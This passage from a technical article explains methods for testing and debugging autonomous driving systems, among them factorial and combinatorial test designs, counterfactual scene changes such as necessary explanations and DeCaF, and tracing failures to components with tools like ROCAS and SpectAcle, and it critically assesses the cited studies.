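If the engineer used the same 100 scenes for all four conditions, and neither fog nor a low sun ever prevented a failure, the engineer can also use the table to estimate how many of the 30 failures needed both conditions. The 24-point interaction is the number of scenes that fail only with both conditions, minus the number that pass in clear weather under a high sun but fail with fog alone and also with a low sun alone. Fog alone causes only two extra failures, so there are at most two scenes of the second kind, and between 24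 and 26 of the 30 failures needed both conditions. An interaction of zero would be harder to interpret, because scenes that need both conditions to fail could cancel out scenes in which either is enough.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether effects are compared as ratios or as differences. Fog triples the failure rate under a high sun, and a low sun quadruples it in clear air. If the two effects multiplied, the rate with both would be 12%. An engineer comparing ratios would then find no interaction, while one comparing differences would find an interaction of 6 points, because adding the effects predicts a rate of 6%. Differences are more useful for estimating how many crashes a change would prevent. In the table above, the rate with both is 30%, which exceeds both predictions.

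### What the perception study found

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a factorial comparison of this kind, run at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The researchers tested whether image-recognition networks detected a stop sign as a simulated car approached it at 30 miles per hour. They varied fog, rain, cloud, sun height and sun direction across three levels each, and how much of the sign was hidden across four, which gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios.

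They measured sensitivity by the spread of the networks' confidence scores. For YOLOv8, one of the five networks, the spread was highest with fog density at its maximum of 66.67% and the sun at its lowest setting. That setting is 10 degrees below the horizon, so "low sun" here means night rather than glare.

This result suggests that fog at night deserves attention, but it doesn't establish an interaction. If fog and darkness each increased the spread by a fixed amount, the spread would still be highest with both. In the invented table, replacing 30% with 6% removes the interaction, but the foggy, low-sun cell is still the highest of the four. Fog and darkness interact if their combined increase exceeds the sum of their separate increases, and a full factorial design provides the runs needed to check this.

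Spread is also an imperfect indicator of failure, because it is small when all the networks miss the sign. In one clear-weather run where the researchers had altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture, the average confidence fell to about 0.15 as the car approached, and the spread narrowed.

Several runs involved a more obvious hazard, an ambulance parked partly in front of the sign. The car needed 25.55 metres to stop, and the researchers required an average confidence of at least 0.75 before it had to start braking.

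| Weather | Ambulance | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, sun high | No | Well before 25.55 m |
| Clear, sun at 23° | Yes | Under 13.55 m |
| Heavy rain, night | Yes | About 12.55 m |
| Heavy rain, some cloud, sun at 23° | Yes | 11 to 12 m |
| Some rain and fog, heavy cloud, night | Yes | 11 to 12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues attribute the late detection in daytime rain to the combined effect of the weather and the ambulance. But with the ambulance there, the networks detected the sign far too late even in clear weather, and bad weather delayed detection by only another metre or two. Separating the two factors would require the matching rainy run without the ambulance. The car kept a constant speed throughout, so these are failures of perception and not yet of the whole control loop.

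### Covering every pair with a few runs

A full factorial comparison of six factors took 972 runs, and each additional three-level factor would triple that number. Software testers avoid this growth by using a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. The number t is called the strength of the array. With t = 2 and four on/off factors, five runs are enough:

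| Run | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On | On |
| 2 | Off | Off | Off | On |
| 3 | Off | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | Off | On | Off | Off |
| 5 | On | Off | Off | Off |

For any two columns, the five rows include on–on, on–off, off–on and off–off. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the exact minimum for on/off factors. N runs can cover all pairs of up to

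C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

factors, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Six runs therefore cover all pairs of 10 factors, which have 1,024 combinations. Seven runs cover all pairs of 15 factors, which have 32,768.

Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a complete control loop in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. Their simulated car used a neural network to detect other vehicles and a pedestrian who walked out between parked cars. The 16 factors included the models and colours of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there was fog. These factors have about 31 billion combinations, but 47 simulations covered all 2,562 pairs of values. The researchers then searched near the most promising of the 47 for near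 misses and very low-speed collisions, which mark the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. With a total of 200 simulations each, this two-stage search came closer to the boundary on average than random sampling did.

A covering array can miss a failure that depends on more factors than the array's strength. Suppose the car crashes only when A and B are on and C is off. None of the five runs above has that combination, so the car passes all five.

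How often factors interact to cause a failure depends on the system. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses of software fault reports in which testing all pairs of parameter values could detect over 70% of faults, testing all triples about 90%, and testing all combinations of six nearly all of them.

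Results for train-control software were much worse. In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), tests of all pairs of settings found 52% of deliberately inserted faults on average, compared with 57% for all triples and 60% for all combinations of four. The software's behaviour depended on timing and exact continuous values, which combinations of a few fixed settings don't capture.

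A car steered by a neural network is more like the train than like ordinary software, so the higher detection rates probably shouldn't be expected to carry over. The LiteRacer results also suggest that considering only pairs isn't enough, since the smallest sufficient explanation typically had three obstacles in the scenes with 12 or 15.

### Identifying the combination that causes failures

A covering array can detect a failure without identifying its cause. If only run 1 fails in the five-run example, the cause could be any of the six pairs of factors that are both on, since none of those pairs appears in another run. It could also be a combination of three or four factors.

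Identifying the cause takes more runs, either chosen after the failure or planned in advance. Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) describe two kinds of planned design. Write ρ(T) for the set of runs that contain a combination T. If the engineer assumes that exactly one combination of t factors causes failures, the designs have these requirements:

- **Covering array:** ρ(T) is never empty, so every combination gets tested.
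- **Locating array:** ρ(T) and ρ(T′) differ for any two combinations T and T′, so each possible cause produces a different pattern of failed runs.
- **Detecting array:** ρ(T) is never contained in ρ(T′) for two different combinations, so every harmless combination appears in at least one run that passes.

For a shopping app with four settings and 72 possible configurations, the example test suites use 13 tests to cover all pairs of setting values, 19 to locate one faulty pair, and 24 to form a detecting array.

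*Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing* (Jin and Tsuchiya, 2018) gives the example of a mobile phone with five features. Suppose that, of 15 tests, only the one with every feature at its first setting fails. That test contains ten pairs of settings. Nine also appear in passing tests, so the remaining pair, a graphical email viewer with a 2-megapixel camera, must be the cause.

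This reasoning works only if there is one faulty pair. If there are two, the failed runs may match the pattern of a third, harmless pair, and a tester using a locating array would blame that pair. A detecting array reduces this risk. Because a faulty combination never appears in a passing run, the tester never clears one, as Jin and colleagues point out, even when there are more of them than expected. Some harmless combinations may remain under suspicion, however. *Disjoint spread systems and fault location* (2021) states the assumptions behind such designs as limits on the number of faulty combinations and the number of factors in each.

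Some causes cannot be separated, however many runs the engineer makes. If fog alone always causes a failure, the engineer cannot tell whether combining fog with a low sun would also cause one for a separate reason, because every run with both contains fog. Other factors always occur together. In the stop-sign study, the simulator's rain setting controls puddles, falling rain and water droplets on the camera, so the engineer would need separate controls to find out which of the three caused the networks' errors.

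These designs also assume that a faulty combination fails every time. In the invented weather table, the car passes 70% of its runs in fog with a low sun, so a tester who ran that combination once would probably clear it. Ten independent runs would all pass only about 3% of the time. But the car also fails occasionally under the other conditions, so a single failure in ten runs wouldn't prove much, and the engineer has to compare failure rates.

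An engineer with a repeatable simulator can usually choose each run after seeing the result of the last, so a large locating or detecting array is unnecessary. The engineer can find a failing combination with a small covering array, then use delta debugging to reduce the differences between the failing run and a passing one. Locating and detecting arrays are more useful when all the runs must be chosen in advance, for example because they take place on a rented test track or on many computers at once.

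## Finding the smallest change that avoids the failure

An engineer who knows which obstacles combined to cause a crash still has to decide which ones to move. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal prevents the original crash. A scene with 18 movable obstacles has 262,144 possible sets, but an algorithm that Yaacov and colleagues published in October 2026 usually finds a necessary explanation in far fewer runs than testing every set would take.

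### Searching by removal

The algorithm closely resembles the responsibility-guided search for sufficient explanations, except that it starts with the full scene and takes obstacles away:

1. Run the crash scene and list the obstacles that the car observed and that someone could move.
2. Try m random removals of listed obstacles, and use the ones that changed the outcome to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility, as in the earlier search.
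3. Starting from the original scene, remove obstacles in order of score and run the car after each removal, until the outcome changes.
4. Test every subset of the removed obstacles and keep the smallest one whose removal changes the outcome.

Here too, a poor ranking adds runs but does not make the answer wrong. However, a smaller explanation may exist outside the set removed in step 3.

Yaacov and colleagues leave the struck obstacle off the list in step 1, because it would otherwise get the maximum score and the algorithm would keep returning it. In the idealised LiteRacer scene, an algorithm with accurate scores would instead remove obstacle 5 first and return {5}, or {1, 3} if the engineer can't move obstacle 5 either.

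Yaacov and colleagues guarantee that the algorithm finds an answer if removing every obstacle prevents the crash, but the algorithm never removes the struck obstacle, so the guarantee may not hold. An engineer can check by running the car once with every listed obstacle removed. If the original crash no longer happens, the algorithm will find an answer. If the car still hits the struck obstacle, removing only some of the listed obstacles might still prevent the crash, since an obstacle left in place can prevent one, but the algorithm may not find such a removal.

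### How many runs the ranking saves

Yaacov and colleagues tested the algorithm on 12 types of LiteRacer track and three types of MetaDrive road. For each type, they used 100 crashes, 20 for each number of obstacles from 15 to 19, and took 50 samples per crash. Their baseline, an exhaustive search, tries the smallest sets first and stops at the first success, which makes it stronger than the baseline in the June study of sufficient explanations.

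| Track | Obstacles | Exhaustive search, runs | Guided search, runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, straight and curved segments, long and narrow | 18 | 447 | 97 | 78% |
| LiteRacer, lane shifts, long and wide | 15 | 161 | 52 | 68% |
| LiteRacer, straight and curved segments, short and narrow | 19 | 3,169 | 2,305 | 27% |
| MetaDrive, straight | 17 | 1,601 | 1,213 | 24% |
| MetaDrive, curved | 19 | 340 | 324 | 5% |

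Guided search needed fewer runs in all 75 combinations of track type and obstacle count, but the size of the reduction varied widely. Both methods needed many runs on the short, narrow track. With 18 movable obstacles, testing every set of up to three takes 988 runs, so at least some of the crashes on that track must have required removing four or more. Guided search also seems to have ranked the obstacles badly there. Step 4 takes 2,048 runs if step 3 has removed 11 obstacles, which would account for most of the 2,305 runs.

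Yaacov and colleagues describe these figures as total runs, but that is hard to reconcile with the 52 runs on the lane-shift track. Subtracting the 50 samples leaves two runs, which is enough only if removing a single obstacle stops the crash. In that case, exhaustive search would have needed at most 15 runs, but it needed 161. If the figures exclude the samples, guided search needed more runs than exhaustive search in two of the 75 settings, both in MetaDrive. On the curved road with 19 obstacles, for example, it would have needed 374 runs, compared with 340 for exhaustive search.

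### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Shifting an obstacle slightly is often enough to avoid a failure, so an engineer doesn't need to remove it. The result is a counterfactual scenario, a changed version of the failed scene in which the failure does not occur. To find one, Yaacov and colleagues first use a third of the simulation budget to find necessary explanations. In each remaining run, the program picks one of these explanations at random and shifts its obstacles by random amounts, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. With a budget of 400 runs, about 133 go to the first stage and 267 to the second.

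They compared this method with a random search, which shifts obstacles without first looking for an explanation, and with a tool called DeCaF.

### How DeCaF learns which inputs pass

Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, designed DeCaF for systems modelled in Simulink, a widely used engineering simulator. The inputs to these systems are signals that change over time, such as throttle and brake, and DeCaF describes each signal by a few settings at regular intervals. It has four steps:

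1. **Generate tests.** A search looks for inputs with low robustness scores, and DeCaF labels the lowest-scoring input it finds as a pass or a fail. Ghazal and colleagues ran 30 or 50 such searches per requirement, each with up to 300 iterations.
2. **Learn a surrogate.** DeCaF trains a cheap substitute for the simulator that predicts from the settings whether a test will pass. One option is an M5 model tree, which divides the possible inputs into regions and fits a simple formula to each.
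3. **Propose and replay changes.** DeCaF looks for inputs that are close to the failing one and that the surrogate expects to pass. It can change settings at random, evolve a population of candidates with a genetic algorithm, or look up the nearest passing examples in its data. It then runs each candidate in the simulator, since the surrogate may be wrong.
4. **Infer a rule.** From the changed inputs, another M5 tree extracts conditions under which the system should pass.

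The surrogate learns only correlations between settings and results, although Ghazal and colleagues call it a causal model. The evidence that a change avoids the failure comes from the replay in the simulator.

In one DeCaF example, the engine of a vehicle with an automatic transmission exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute within 10 seconds. DeCaF makes the test pass by changing two throttle settings and one brake setting. Its rule limits the throttle to 54.5 for the first 7 seconds, limits it to 59.3 for another 7 seconds starting at about second 36, and requires a brake setting of at least 212.3 between about seconds 17 and 33. If the requirement covers only the first 10 seconds, as the example suggests, the last two conditions apply too late to affect the result, so the explanation includes two unnecessary changes.

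### What DeCaF's scores measure

Ghazal and colleagues use two scores to look for problems of this kind:

- **Necessity** is meant to detect unneeded changes. For each successful repair, they restore one input signal at a time to its failing version and rerun the test. If the failure returns, the change to that signal was necessary.
- **Sufficiency** measures whether the changed settings are enough on their own. They keep those settings, give all the others random values 50 times, and calculate the fraction of runs that pass.

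Both scores evaluate a repair, while necessary and sufficient explanations are sets of obstacles. A necessary explanation would automatically pass the necessity test, because the crash returns if the engineer puts back any one of the removed obstacles.

The tests covered an automatic transmission, an adaptive cruise control, and a line of five cars in which four follow a leader. Across these systems, 402 tests violated a requirement. The table shows three of the six configurations.

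| How DeCaF proposes changes | Surrogate | Failing tests repaired | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest passing examples | M5 tree | 82% | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Genetic algorithm | Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 70% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Random changes | M5 tree | 55% | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The configuration that repaired the most tests also made the most unnecessary changes, probably because the nearest passing example in a small data set can differ from the failing test in many settings. Ghazal and colleagues consider the genetic algorithm with a random forest the best compromise.

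The top configuration repaired 93% of failing tests for both the transmission and the cruise control, but 59% for the line of cars. Its 82% average gives each system equal weight, and pooling all 402 tests lowers it to about 78%.

The necessity scores were 0.53 for the transmission, 0.13 for the line of cars and 1.00 for the cruise control. The cruise control scored 1.00 in all six configurations. If its only input signal is the acceleration of the car in front, that score would be automatic, because restoring the signal would recreate the original failing test. Excluding the cruise control, the average necessity score is 0.33.

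The sufficiency score of 0.88 comes only from the line of cars. In the other two systems, the repairs changed every setting, so no settings were left to randomise.

The inferred rules are short, averaging fewer than two conditions, but they aren't reliable enough to treat as safety guarantees. When Ghazal and colleagues drew new values for the changed settings from within the rules' limits, 71% of the resulting inputs passed under the top configuration, and the other 29% failed despite satisfying a rule for passing.

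### The three methods compared

Yaacov and colleagues ran all three methods on the same kinds of crash scenes, using the DeCaF configuration with the highest repair rate. They measured validity (whether the new scene avoids the original failure), the distance between the new scene and the original, and computing time.

In LiteRacer, both random search and the method based on necessary explanations avoided the original crash every time, even with only 100 runs. DeCaF sometimes failed. Because random search did just as well, this result is weak evidence for the new method. The methods differed more clearly in MetaDrive. The next table shows how many of 100 crashes each method avoided on each type of road, with a budget of 100 runs per crash.

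| MetaDrive road | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 87 | 59 | 74 |
| Straight | 74 | 27 | 38 |
| Mixed | 80 | 54 | 60 |

The method based on necessary explanations still had the highest validity in every MetaDrive setting with 400 runs, though it did not always succeed.

With 400 runs, necessary explanations also produced the scenes closest to the original, on average, in 74 of the 75 settings. The exception was the long, narrow lane-shift track with 15 obstacles, where the average distance was 0.39 for DeCaF, 0.49 for necessary explanations and 0.70 for random search. On the same track with 16 obstacles, necessary explanations averaged 0.18 and DeCaF 0.51. Each average covers at most 20 crashes, so a few unusual ones could have caused the reversal. In the 19-obstacle scenes, the two methods came about equally close with fewer runs, and the gap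 between them widened as the number of runs increased.

These averages include only crashes that all three methods avoided. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out many of the harder scenes in MetaDrive.

Much of the advantage over random search may come from moving fewer obstacles. The distance is Euclidean, so if a method shifts n obstacles by δ each, the total distance is δ√n. Shifting 18 obstacles therefore gives three times the distance of shifting two. A more demanding baseline would shift only one or two randomly chosen obstacles. If its changes were just as small, finding the necessary explanation first would have added little.

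Finding the explanation first did not noticeably increase computing time. On the short, narrow sine-shaped track with 15 obstacles, 400 runs took 11 minutes with this approach, the same as with random search, and 18 minutes with DeCaF. DeCaF was slower in every setting.

The comparison does not show which method is better for the problems DeCaF was built to solve. The transmission example has ten settings, whereas a scene with 15 to 19 obstacles has 30 to 38 coordinates, and a small shift in one of them can send the car down a different path. A surrogate trained on a few hundred runs may not predict such changes well. For obstacle layouts, necessary explanations are the better choice on this evidence. Yaacov and colleagues did not test them on throttle and brake signals, which have no obvious "absent" value.

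### Exchanging one crash for another

After an environmental factor is removed, the car may avoid the original crash but hit something else instead of finishing its run. Elimelech and colleagues introduced the comparison of failure types for reproducing crashes. For that purpose, a successful run and a different crash are equivalent because neither reproduces the original. The difference matters when the aim is to avoid failure, but the outcome variable O is 0 in both cases.

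Yaacov and colleagues describe the task as finding a similar scene "in which the system passes", but their algorithm accepts any change of outcome, and their validity score requires only that the original failure does not occur. They do not report how many of the new scenes ended in another crash, so the validity figures are upper limits on how often the car completed its task. They describe their code as public, so another group could rerun the experiments and count the new crashes.

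Many of the changed scenes could replace one collision with another, because the tracks are crowded and the method favours small changes. Moving an obstacle just far enough that the car hits a neighbouring one instead may take a smaller change than clearing a path to the end zone. If so, choosing the closest valid scene would tend to select scenes with a new collision over scenes where the car reaches the end zone. This applies to all three methods, so their ranking by distance could change if a scene had to end in success.

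The fix is to replace the condition "the outcome changed" with "the car completed the task" throughout the algorithm. Before the search, the engineer should check that the car succeeds when the struck obstacle is the only one on the track. If it doesn't, the search may have no solution.

Any set of obstacles whose removal lets the car finish also stops the original crash when removed, so it must contain at least one necessary explanation. Suppose removing obstacle 5 makes the car miss obstacle 6 but hit obstacle 4, and removing both 4 and 5 lets it finish. Then {5} is a necessary explanation and {4, 5} is a full repair. An engineer who has found {5} can look for obstacles to add to it, but should also try other necessary explanations, such as {1, 3}, because removing one of those might let the car finish without further changes.

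Sometimes a change that replaces one crash with another is still worth making, for example if the car hits a plastic cone instead of a parked van. The engineer should then report the new crash along with the change that caused it.

DeCaF avoids this problem because a repaired test has to satisfy the whole requirement. But it checks only the requirement that failed. Easing off the throttle to protect the engine could violate a separate requirement to reach a certain speed, so the engineer should check the repaired input against all the other requirements.

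### Changes that someone can make

A change can explain a failure even if no one could make it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, made this point about automated decisions on loans and bail. A rejected loan applicant may learn which profile would have been approved but not how to achieve that profile. They proposed searching for the smallest set of actions that would change the decision, instead of the nearest successful profile. The two can differ because one action may have several effects, as when a better-paid job raises income at once and savings later.

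In an obstacle scene, moving one obstacle does not move the others, so whether a change is feasible depends mainly on whether someone can move that obstacle. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines a change as actionable if it alters only features that the person can feasibly change. The list of movable obstacles in step 1 of the removal algorithm imposes the same condition, but the engineer has to write that list. A warehouse operator might list the pallets and leave out the pillars. A car manufacturer can list every obstacle on its own test track but none of the parked cars on a public street.

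Even among movable objects, the shortest move is not always the easiest. Euclidean distance treats ten centimetres the same for a traffic cone and a loaded shelf, so an engineer planning a real repair should weight each obstacle's movement by how hard the obstacle is to move.

The closest successful scene can also be a fragile repair, because it tends to be only slightly different from scenes that crash. If a worker places the cone a few centimetres away from its new position, the crash may return. The engineer should move the cone further than the minimum and rerun the scene with several small errors in its position.

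In Ghazal and colleagues' cruise control example, the car must stay at least 50 metres behind the one in front. Under DeCaF's rule, the car meets this requirement when the front car's acceleration stays at or above −0.5 during the first five seconds, so the failure came from the front car slowing down. This explains the failure, but the manufacturer cannot act on it directly because it cannot control how other people brake. It could list the rule as a condition for using the system, but if the units are metres per second squared, even gentle braking would break the rule, and the system would need a better controller.

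## Tracing a failure to a component

A manufacturer that has to improve the car itself must first find out which part to change. To do this, an engineer has to keep the scene fixed and change parts of the car. Moving or removing obstacles cannot show which part to change, because the car stays the same throughout.

In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe a simulated car that made an emergency stop in a roundabout. One of the car's neural networks uses camera images to estimate the probability that the car should brake. The estimate is normally close to zero when no red light is in view, but a red truck ahead raised it to about 0.2. The software brakes whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1, so the car stopped.

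The truck, the threshold and the network's estimate were all causes of the stop. The car drives on if the engineer removes the truck or raises the threshold to 0.5, and an estimate near zero would not have triggered the brakes. Each explanation describes a different intervention on the same run, and the most useful one depends on what the person asking can change.

Something can cause a failure without being at fault. The truck, for example, was allowed to be in the roundabout. To call a component faulty, an engineer needs a standard for that component, such as "the estimate must stay below 0.1 when the road is clear and no light is red".

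### Two defects that are harmless alone

In an invented example, a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The perception module reports the obstacle when it is d metres away, and the control module then commands constant braking of a m/s². The car needs 20²/(2a) = 200/a metres to stop, so it crashes if a × d is less than 200. At best, the sensor detects the obstacle at 50 metres and the car brakes at 8 m/s².

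| Detection distance | Braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 8 m/s² | 25 m | Stops with 25 m to spare |
| 35 m | 8 m/s² | 25 m | Stops with 10 m to spare |
| 50 m | 5 m/s² | 40 m | Stops with 10 m to spare |
| 35 m | 5 m/s² | 40 m | Crashes |
| 22 m | 8 m/s² | 25 m | Crashes |
| 50 m | 3.5 m/s² | 57 m | Crashes |

Late detection at 35 metres and weak braking at 5 m/s² cause a crash only when they occur together, so repairing either one prevents it. Yet the perception team can correctly report that its module is safe with full braking, and the control team can correctly report that its module is safe with early detection.

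Different faults can also produce the same crash. In all three crashes in the table, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, so we can't tell from the place and speed of the impact whether perception, control or both failed. If both defects are severe, with detection at 22 metres and braking at 3.5 m/s², repairing only one doesn't prevent the crash, so an engineer who tests the repairs one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither component is at fault.

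A change to a healthy component can prevent a crash too. With detection at 35 metres and braking at 5 m/s², the car would have stopped with 2.6 metres to spare if the planner had slowed it to 18 m/s. That doesn't make the planner faulty, because fault depends on what the design requires of each part. Both the detection and braking modules failed their requirements if the design calls for detection by 45 metres and braking of at least 7 m/s². If it requires only 30 metres and 4.5 m/s², both modules met them, and the fault lies in requirements that permit a crash.

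Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that a driving system may call each module hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario. A tester can usually tell whether the whole drive passed or failed, but not whether a particular call was correct.

### Replacing a component's behaviour

One way to test a suspected component is to replace it with something that behaves differently. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this without looking inside the component. They treat it as a table that lists an output for every input, and search for the entries that caused the failure:

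1. Divide the possible inputs and outputs into small ranges, called cells, until a table that maps each input cell to one output cell fails in the same way as the original component.
2. Fill in the table at random and run the system. Repeat until a table passes or the number of attempts reaches a limit.
3. Change the passing table back towards the original one step at a time, keeping each step that still lets the system pass.

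The entries that still differ at the end are the reported cause, and the new table is the repair.

They tested this on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must roll back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A small neural network failed to get the car to its goal within 110 time steps. The researchers divided position and velocity into 252 input cells and the engine command into 20 output cells. They found three repairs, and all three got the car to the goal in time. The one they describe in detail changed the output in 153 of the 252 input cells. Step 3 took about two and a half hours for this repair, or 83 minutes with a faster search that skips some of the intermediate steps.

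The reported cause is larger than it needs to be. The controller gives one command per time step, so a run of 110 steps can use at most 110 cells. At least 43 of the 153 changes could therefore be undone without altering the repaired run, which violates the minimality requirement in Lu and colleagues' definition. This is probably because step 3 goes through the table only once, and a change that mattered early on can stop mattering after later steps alter the car's path. Undoing the changes in all unused cells would be an easy improvement.

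When the search succeeds, the repair has already worked in the simulator, but only from one starting state, and the same table might fail from another. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the repaired component was faulty, since a better controller can make up for late detection.

When the search fails, the guarantee is statistical. To conclude with 95% confidence that no more than a fraction p of all tables would pass, the method needs

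N = (1/p − 1) × 1.96²

failed attempts in a row, which is 3,838 for p = 0.001. Lu and colleagues take such a result as a sign that the cause lies in the environment, in another component, or in this component together with another. That inference is weak. There are 20²⁵² possible tables for the mountain car. If a repair needed one specific output in each of ten cells, only one random table in about 10¹³ would contain it, and 3,838 attempts would almost certainly miss it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny fraction of such a large space can still contain many repairs.

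The tables also become impractical for cameras and lidar. The LiteRacer car's lidar image has 5,000 pixels, so even two levels per pixel would give 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ input cells.

### Finding one bad decision

A repaired table shows how the controller should behave in many situations, but an engineer may want to know which decision ruined a particular run. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* presents a search for such decisions in a large collection of recorded runs. A decision counts as the cause of a failure if it meets three conditions:

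- In some run, the decision occurs and the failure follows.
- In another run, neither the decision nor the failure occurs.
- In every run that matches the failed one in the relevant variables and includes the decision, the failure also follows.

The first two conditions need only one example each, so the program searches a small sample of the runs and enlarges it if it finds none. The third applies to every matching run. To check it faster, the program merges similar states, then corrects the merged model where it contains states that the real system doesn't have. The researchers express the conditions as logical constraints for the solver Z3 or use ordinary data-search tools.

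For a simulated lunar lander, this approach handled 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds. Without the sampling and merging, Z3 exceeded a 20-minute limit at 20,000 runs, and the data-search tools exceeded it at 55,000.

In one lander example, wind blows from the left and two controllers overuse the right engine to counter it. Both landers drift to the same position, 0.32 units left of the centre of the landing pad. One controller then fires its left engine and lands 0.02 units from the centre. The other fires its main engine and misses the pad, ending up 0.36 units away. The researchers conclude that firing the main engine at that moment caused the failure.

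This comparison isolates a cause less well than removing an obstacle and rerunning the scene. The lander runs came from more than 570 different networks, so two runs that diverge at one decision may also have different controllers making all the later decisions. The study's F-16 example has the same problem, although its autopilot uses a conventional controller. Two flights begin at the same altitude and speed. In the failed flight, the autopilot sets the throttle to 0.64, then to full, and pitches the nose up by nearly 45 degrees. It then overcorrects and exceeds the aircraft's limit on the angle between the wing and the airflow. In the successful flight, the throttle stays at zero for the first two steps and the climb is gentler. The researchers identify the initial throttle setting as the actual cause, but the failed flight might still have succeeded if the autopilot had reduced the throttle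 at the second step. Rerunning that flight with only the first command changed would test their conclusion.

The search also omits the minimality condition. Its conclusions apply only to the runs in the collection, so a new run could contain the same decision and end without a failure.

### Ranking a network's weights

An engineer who has decided that the network is at fault may want to know which of its weights, the numbers fitted in training, to adjust. *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that programmers use to find faulty lines of code. The method treats a line as suspicious if it runs often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones. But all of a network's weights take part in every decision, so SpectAcle counts a weight as active only when it is among the most influential in its layer. It estimates influence from the weight's share of the input to its neuron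 and how strongly that neuron affects the final command.

For each weight, the program counts three things:

- F, the decisions in failed runs for which the weight was active
- F′, the decisions in failed runs for which it was not
- P, the decisions in successful runs for which it was active

For failed runs, it considers only decisions made before the violation, and scales the counts so that short runs matter as much as long ones. Of the five scoring formulas the researchers compared, the best was

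score = ½ × [F/(F + F′) + F/(F + P)].

A weight that was active throughout the failed runs (F = 4, F′ = 0) but for only one decision in a successful run (P = 1) scores ½ × (1 + 0.8) = 0.9. Giving more importance to decisions shortly before the violation improved the ranking in 63% of comparisons.

To test the method, Lyu and colleagues started with networks that passed all 100 tests in simulations of a car following another, an engine's fuel supply, a steam condenser and a water tank. They altered one to five weights and kept the versions that passed 10 to 90 tests. This produced 6,067 faulty controllers with 18 to 675 weights each.

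SpectAcle's score is the share of altered weights found as an engineer goes down its ranking, averaged over the top 20% of the list. Random guessing scores about 0.10. The best version overall scored between 0.15 and 0.61 across 13 combinations of system and requirement, with a median of 0.28. This is clearly better than chance, but it gives only modest support to the claim that SpectAcle can detect most of the faults. The share found by the end of the top 20% is higher than the average, but reaching that point means examining up to 135 weights in the largest networks.

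Lyu and colleagues also used a repair program to adjust only the suspected weights in 12 of the faulty controllers. Eleven then passed every test, and the twelfth passed 82%, up from 53%. However, for each controller, the researchers chose the ranking that captured all the altered weights in the shortest list. An engineer with a real fault couldn't do that without already knowing which weights were faulty. The repair program also used the same tests that had produced the ranking, so the results don't show how the repaired controllers would handle new situations.

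The artificial faults probably make the task easier than in practice. A network that drives badly in fog because its training included little fog may not have a small set of wrong weights. The tests also largely exclude defects that are harmless alone. For 11 of the 13 combinations, the researchers built multiple faults by combining altered weights that each caused failures separately, and kept only the sets that made the controller worse together.

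### Changing the scene, then the settings

Many driving systems consist of separate modules with adjustable settings, such as the braking threshold in the roundabout example. ROCAS, the tool that Feng and colleagues built, looks for both the object that triggered an accident and the setting that made the car vulnerable to it:

1. Replay the accident in a simulator.
2. Change the scene. A genetic algorithm alters or removes vehicles, traffic lights and other objects, looking for the smallest change that avoids the accident.
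3. Compare the messages between modules in the original run and the accident-free one, and find the module whose messages diverge first in the chain leading to the accident.
4. Restore the original scene and change only that module's settings, looking for the smallest change that avoids the accident.

In step 4, the car has to behave almost as it originally did until shortly before the accident. Otherwise the search could succeed by leaving the car parked.

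In one accident, the driving system Apollo treated a slow car as a stationary object because the car was moving at 0.98 metres per second, just below Apollo's threshold of 0.99. Raising the car's speed to 1.2 in step 2 prevented the collision, and so did lowering the threshold to 0.5 in step 4, because either change puts the car's speed above the threshold.

Apollo has 1,114 settings, and its four main modules have between 55 and 222 each. Narrowing the search to one module makes it feasible. Without step 3, the search found no faulty setting in 12 hours.

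Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents whose causes earlier research had confirmed. They sorted the accidents into 12 types, three of which account for 116 of the accidents. ROCAS found the faulty setting for 10 of the 12 types. In the other two, no setting could help because the system lacked a necessary feature, such as a way for a stationary car to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side.

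A setting that prevents one accident may cause another. In one case, the car stopped for a traffic light meant for a different road, and ROCAS raised the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A car with that threshold might ignore a real red light if the network's estimate was 0.8. The new settings did better than the old ones on 200 slight variations of the original scenes, but those variations would reveal this danger only if they included such lights. Feng and colleagues say that ROCAS can help fine-tune settings but doesn't fix them.

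Step 3 can also lead the engineer to the wrong module. If the engineer removes the red truck, even a perfect perception module will send different messages, so the first module to diverge may be responding correctly to the changed scene while the fault lies later in the pipeline.

### When more than one component is to blame

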